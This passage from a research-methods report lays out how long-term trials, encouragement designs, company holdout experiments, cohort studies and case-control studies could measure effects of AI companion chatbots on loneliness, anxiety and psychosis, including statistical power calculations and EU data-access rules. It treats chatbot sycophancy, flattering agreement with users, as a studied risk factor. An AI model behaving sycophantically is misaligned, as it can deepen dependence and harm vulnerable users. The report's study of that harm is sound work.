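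A fifth group would have no companion, so the trial could test whether any of the chatbots was better or worse than none. Ibrahim's trial had such a group, but its members had nothing to do between the first and last surveys. In a longer trial, this group could answer the same surveys as everyone else and perhaps keep a short journal. The researchers could not stop its members from confiding in ChatGPT for two years, so they would have to record how many did, because each one would make an effect harder to detect.

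Participants might keep their chatbot for 12 months and answer the main surveys at 6, 12 and 24 months. By six months, much of the novelty should have worn off. The 24-month survey would show whether any differences lasted a year after people stopped using the chatbot.

### How many people the trial would need

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, the formula is

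people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. A difference of d = 0.10 is a sensible target, since it is about the size of the effect on loneliness when Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants. The calculation is

2 × 7.85 / 0.10² ≈ 1,570 people per group

The 1,570 people in each group have to complete the study. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 37.1% returned for the second survey. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol about 4,230 people per group (1,570 / 0.371).

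A 2 × 2 trial would compare everyone given a more sycophantic chatbot with everyone given a less sycophantic one, whether or not the chatbot has memory. Detecting the main effect of sycophancy would therefore require 1,570 people on each side, or 785 with each of the four chatbots. The interaction between sycophancy and memory is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 would require about 3,140 people completing the trial with each chatbot, or 12,560 in all. With 37.1% retention, about 34,000 people would have to enrol, plus the group without a companion.

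Researchers could reduce these numbers by adjusting for starting scores. If loneliness at the start correlated at 0.6 with loneliness a year later, the required number would fall by 36%, from 1,570 to about 1,000 per group. They could also pay people to return, or look only for larger effects.

Enrolling more people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout but doesn't correct the bias that uneven dropout can cause, so a bigger trial could give a more precise estimate that is still wrong. Good retention therefore matters more than a large starting sample.

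### Changing chatbots and stopping rules

A company might replace its model several times during a two-year trial. Researchers could avoid this by running a model on their own computers and never updating it. Participants might then lose interest in a chatbot that was clearly worse than the ones their friends used, and the results would apply to an outdated product.

Alternatively, researchers could allow updates and record the model version, instructions and memory settings behind every reply. They would also send all the chatbots the same test messages each month to check that the more sycophantic ones still agreed more than the others. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 58 sources, similarly call for repeated audits and a published record of each version.

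A chatbot with memory changes even if its model does not. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that a person's 500th interaction is with a meaningfully different chatbot from their 10th, because the chatbot has adapted to them. Researchers running a long-term study would therefore have to save copies of the chatbot's memories of each participant. Otherwise, if a participant became more attached in the eighth month, they could not tell whether the likely reason was a model update or something the chatbot had learned about her.

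A trial this long also needs stopping rules. The researchers would decide in advance which warning signs, such as suicidal messages or delusional beliefs, should prompt a call from a clinician or end a participant's involvement. An independent board would review the results at set times and could close any group whose participants were doing badly.

Checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. If boards compared two identical chatbots five times per trial at the 5% threshold, about 14% of trials would show a significant difference at least once. Boards therefore often demand stronger evidence at early checks, although they may accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

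Ending a trial would take the companion away entirely, which could upset participants, as the changes to Replika upset its users. Participants should know the end date from the start and be able to keep a copy of their conversations. If the board closed a group early, researchers could move participants to a less sycophantic version before ending access, though that would also change the companion's personality.

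Giving people a chatbot for a year to see whether it harms them would be hard to justify. One safeguard would be to compare a chatbot no more sycophantic than popular products with a less sycophantic one. Participants would then face little risk beyond that of apps they can already download. For safety, the researchers would probably also exclude people with a history of psychosis or recent suicidal thoughts, so the trial could not show how such chatbots affect the people most likely to come to serious harm.

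### Encouraging a random half of users to stop

Participants in a trial use a chatbot because researchers gave them one, and people who chose their own companion may react differently. Few of those people would join a trial that randomly assigned them to keep or give up their companion. A randomised encouragement design requires less of them because everyone remains free to continue. Researchers only encourage a random half of users to stop, for example with weekly reminders and a free app that blocks the companion.

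Comparing those who stopped with those who continued would bring back the problem of self-selection. The researchers instead compare everyone they encouraged with everyone they did not, then divide the difference in outcome by the difference in use:

effect of use = difference in average loneliness / difference in share still using

Suppose that after three months 70% of the encouraged group still use their companion, compared with 90% of the other group. Average loneliness is 2.36 in the encouraged group and 2.40 in the other. The estimate is

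(2.36 − 2.40) / (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.04 / −0.20 = 0.20

Encouragement changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the group, so the whole difference of 0.04 points must have come from that fifth. The effect on those people was therefore five times as large, on average. Continuing to use the companion made them 0.20 points lonelier than stopping would have.

The main weakness of this method is that it assumes encouragement affects loneliness only by changing chatbot use. Friendly weekly reminders might make people feel cared for, as the daily check-ins may have done in De Freitas's one-week study. Offering people a place in a walking group would be worse, because it could make them less lonely even if they kept using their chatbot. The method also assumes that encouragement does not annoy anyone into continuing when they would otherwise have stopped.

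The estimate applies only to people who would stop if encouraged but not otherwise. They are probably less attached than those who ignore the reminders, so the estimate may miss the effects on the most dependent users.

The design also needs very large samples. If encouragement led an extra fifth of people to stop, and stopping changed their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups would be 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would require about 39,000 people to complete the study in each group, 25 times as many as detecting a difference of 0.10.

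Encouraging people to stop using a companion is easier for researchers to defend than encouraging them to use it more, because the long-term risks are unknown. Stopping could still remove someone's main source of comfort during a bad month, so researchers would need to check on people who stopped and tell them they were free to start again.

### Experiments that companies could run

Companies already have enough users for samples of this size. When a company introduces a feature such as longer memory, it can keep a random 1% of users on the version without it. Comparing this holdout group with other users for a year or more would show whether the feature's effects fade or build up.

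A chatbot with 10 million users would have 100,000 people in a 1% holdout. Usage logs record how long these people talk to the chatbot but not whether they have friends, so the company would also have to survey them. If 5% replied, the 5,000 replies would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations from a much larger comparison group. But the people who reply may not be typical, particularly if the feature affects who stays with the product.

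Some people in the holdout might hear about the feature and switch to a rival that offers it. A holdout also tests only the feature, so it could show that memory makes a companion more harmful, for example, but not whether users would be better off without a companion.

In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets a feature such as memory, but randomly chosen groups get it in different months. If one group gets it in January and another in July, researchers can compare the two until July. Users may find waiting more acceptable than going without for a year. However, the comparison with people who have never had the feature ends when the last group gets it, so a six-month release is a poor test of effects that take a year to develop.

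Both designs raise a question of consent, because a user who accepts a company's terms of service has not knowingly joined an experiment on her loneliness. The company should tell users about the research and let them leave it. It should never withhold a feature it has good reason to think protects people, such as a better response to suicidal messages. Publicly registering the planned outcomes in advance would make it harder to publish only the favourable results.

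### Following adolescents for several years

Adolescents are still learning how to make friends and settle quarrels, so a companion could affect how they learn skills that adults already have. Assigning a 13-year-old to use a sycophantic companion for years would be hard to justify. Researchers can instead run a cohort study, surveying the same group repeatedly, ideally starting before most of its members use companions.

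As with adults, at least three surveys are needed. Their timing also matters, as *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* shows. It followed 1,200 Chinese students through one semester, with surveys about eight weeks apart. The table gives standardised coefficients linking feeling supported by chatbots at one survey to each outcome at the next.

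| Outcome at the next survey | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Anxiety about social interaction | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The researchers would have found more anxiety whether they had stopped after the second survey or started with it, but stopping there would have shown no clear link with loneliness, while starting there would have shown less loneliness. The paper warns that these results do not establish that the link with loneliness really changed. It suggests that students may have had more use for a chatbot's support late in the semester, when academic pressure was higher.

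The effects after the semester could matter more. Students who were more anxious tended to be lonelier at the next survey, so the anxiety might eventually have outweighed any relief, or it might have faded as the students settled in. Four months of data are not enough to tell which happened.

The researchers did not measure how much time students spent with other people, or whether chatbots had replaced any of it. They asked about support from family and friends only in the first survey, so a student who lost her friends in the second month would still have counted as well supported. This is a serious gap because feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness among students with strong human support but not among those with weak support.

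Some of the published figures also look inconsistent. The average depression score hardly changed between the second and third surveys (from 12.39 to 12.45), but the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. The students were 19 on average and could have used chatbots for any purpose, so the study illustrates the timing problem better than it shows how companions affect teenagers.

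A cohort study could combine its surveys with chat logs that participants donate. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, recommend this for adolescents at high risk of suicide. They report that no study has followed people forward in time to examine how chatbots affect suicide risk or whether young people seek help. They propose sending participants short surveys several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to for support, then matching the answers with their chatbot conversations.

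Participants could download and share transcripts from their own accounts, which takes effort, or use a chatbot run by the researchers, which saves every message but is less like their usual one. Zuromski and colleagues also want studies to record whether participants get treatment. A chatbot that made a teenager feel better for a month could still do harm if she put off seeing a doctor because of it.

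Donated logs are likely to be incomplete. Teenagers may delete embarrassing conversations or share only one of several accounts, and those with the most to hide may not donate at all. A cohort also has to be large, because only a minority of its members will use companions. In Pew's survey, 12% of teenagers had turned to AI for emotional support. At that rate, a cohort of 5,000 would include 600 such users before anyone dropped out. Confounding would remain, because the teenagers would still choose for themselves whether and how to use AI.

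Requiring parents' permission could exclude some of the most relevant teenagers. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle school pupils, and SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes him as saying that they used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". Before anyone joined, the researchers would need to explain what they would keep private and when they would alert an adult. If they collected messages about suicide, they would also need staff to read and respond to them quickly. Chat logs may also contain the secrets of friends who have not agreed to take part.

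Researchers could compare 17- and 18-year-olds after Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, without any company or researcher having to expose minors to a companion. But the comparison could last only months, because the 17-year-olds could return once they turned 18. Many 18-year-olds are also leaving school, which changes their social lives regardless of the ban.

### Studying rare harms

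Even a trial with thousands of participants would be too small for the rarest harms. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a psychiatric crisis each year without a companion, and 2 in 1,000 have one with a companion. For two groups with risks p₁ and p₂, the number needed at 80% power is

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, this gives about 23,500 people per group. The researchers would expect about 24 crises in the first group and 47 in the second.

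No realistic trial could detect smaller increases. If 3 in 10,000 people had a first psychosis each year and chatbots raised that risk by a tenth, a one-year trial would need about 5.5 million people per group to detect the increase.

Linked health records could make large observational studies affordable. For users who consent, researchers would match these users' chatbot records with their later hospital admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. They could compare heavy users with light users or non-users of similar age and medical history. Unlike a search of clinicians' notes, this method would not depend on a doctor having asked about chatbots.

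The comparison would still be observational. Early symptoms might lead to both heavy use and a later admission, so the researchers would have to establish when the symptoms began. They would also miss people who became ill but never sought treatment. Privacy is a particular concern because the data would combine intimate conversations with medical histories. The researchers could reduce the risk by linking only the dates and amounts of use, but then they could not measure sycophancy.

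A case-control study needs far fewer people. Researchers start with people who have had the illness (cases) and similar people who have not (controls), then compare their earlier chatbot use. The table gives an invented example that compares use during the year before the cases' first symptoms.

| | Heavy companion use | No heavy companion use |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with a first psychosis | 20 | 180 |
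| 800 people without psychosis | 40 | 760 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

(20 / 180) / (40 / 760) ≈ 2.1

For a rare illness, an odds ratio of 2.1 means heavy users have roughly twice the risk of other people. The 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 1.2 to 3.7, so the increase could be slight or large. The study would need only 1,000 people because researchers would not have to wait for cases to appear.

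The greatest weakness of a case-control study is the timing of exposure. If researchers counted conversations from the weeks before a hospital admission, they would include heavy use caused by the illness itself. Patients and their families may also search their memories for an explanation, which healthy controls have no reason to do, so dated chat logs would be better evidence than recollection. The choice of controls could also hide a real risk. Recruiting them from a chatbot forum, for example, would make heavy use look normal.

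Someone with acute psychosis may not be able to give informed consent. Researchers would usually have to wait until the patient had recovered enough to decide, and ask again before reading any conversations. Patients who never recover that far would be missing from the study unless the law allowed someone else to decide for them, so the study could undercount the most severe cases.

### Research plans and access to company data

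Several groups have published research agendas, which set priorities but do not recruit participants. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced one such agenda, set by psychologists and campaigners who met at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, its seven priorities include attachment and relationships, dependency, and the development of children and adolescents. The coalition also plans shared research infrastructure and a continually updated review of the evidence. Some of its backers are campaign groups, so registering its studies in advance would be especially useful.

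SmarterArticles also reports that an expert workshop for the World Health Organization recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and that a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for comparative trials and standard safety tests. That paper is about AI in mental health care, so the trials it calls for might not include people who use chatbots for company. The UCSF study has a more specific plan, but it concerns psychosis.

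Many of the designs above need data that only companies hold. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain some of it. The Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot.

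OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that the Digital Services Act places on ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. This helps research on companionship, because researchers can request internal data only to study such "systemic risks" in the EU or efforts to reduce them.

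*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data from a company. They can apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, but this is little help in studying private conversations. For internal data, a national regulator must first approve the researchers and their project, then send the request to the company. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Coimisiún na Meán.

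Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can protect it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data they can request, including individual users' engagement histories and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. The company should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could help researchers identify which version of a chatbot someone was using.

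These examples mostly suit social media and shopping sites and do not include conversations with chatbots. A team that wanted chat logs or stored memories would have to persuade the regulator that less sensitive data would not be enough. A company cannot automatically refuse a request because the data is commercially sensitive, but that sensitivity can lead to stricter conditions, such as letting researchers view the data only in a secure computing environment.

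The system has been slow to start. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, about seven months after the process opened, and that no researcher had yet received any data. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators met the companies on 19 May to help launch the first requests. *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes what one team learned when its request was rejected.

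The right to request internal data also covers only the very large services, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. It would not cover a companion app with 5 million European users, even if they were far more attached to it than the average ChatGPT user is to ChatGPT. Researchers studying smaller apps still have to rely on donated logs or the companies' cooperation.

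The law also cannot produce results from experiments that nobody has run. The European Commission accepts that a company may be unable to provide data because they do not exist. If a company has never kept a long-term holdout group or asked its users about loneliness, even a successful request will not provide those data.
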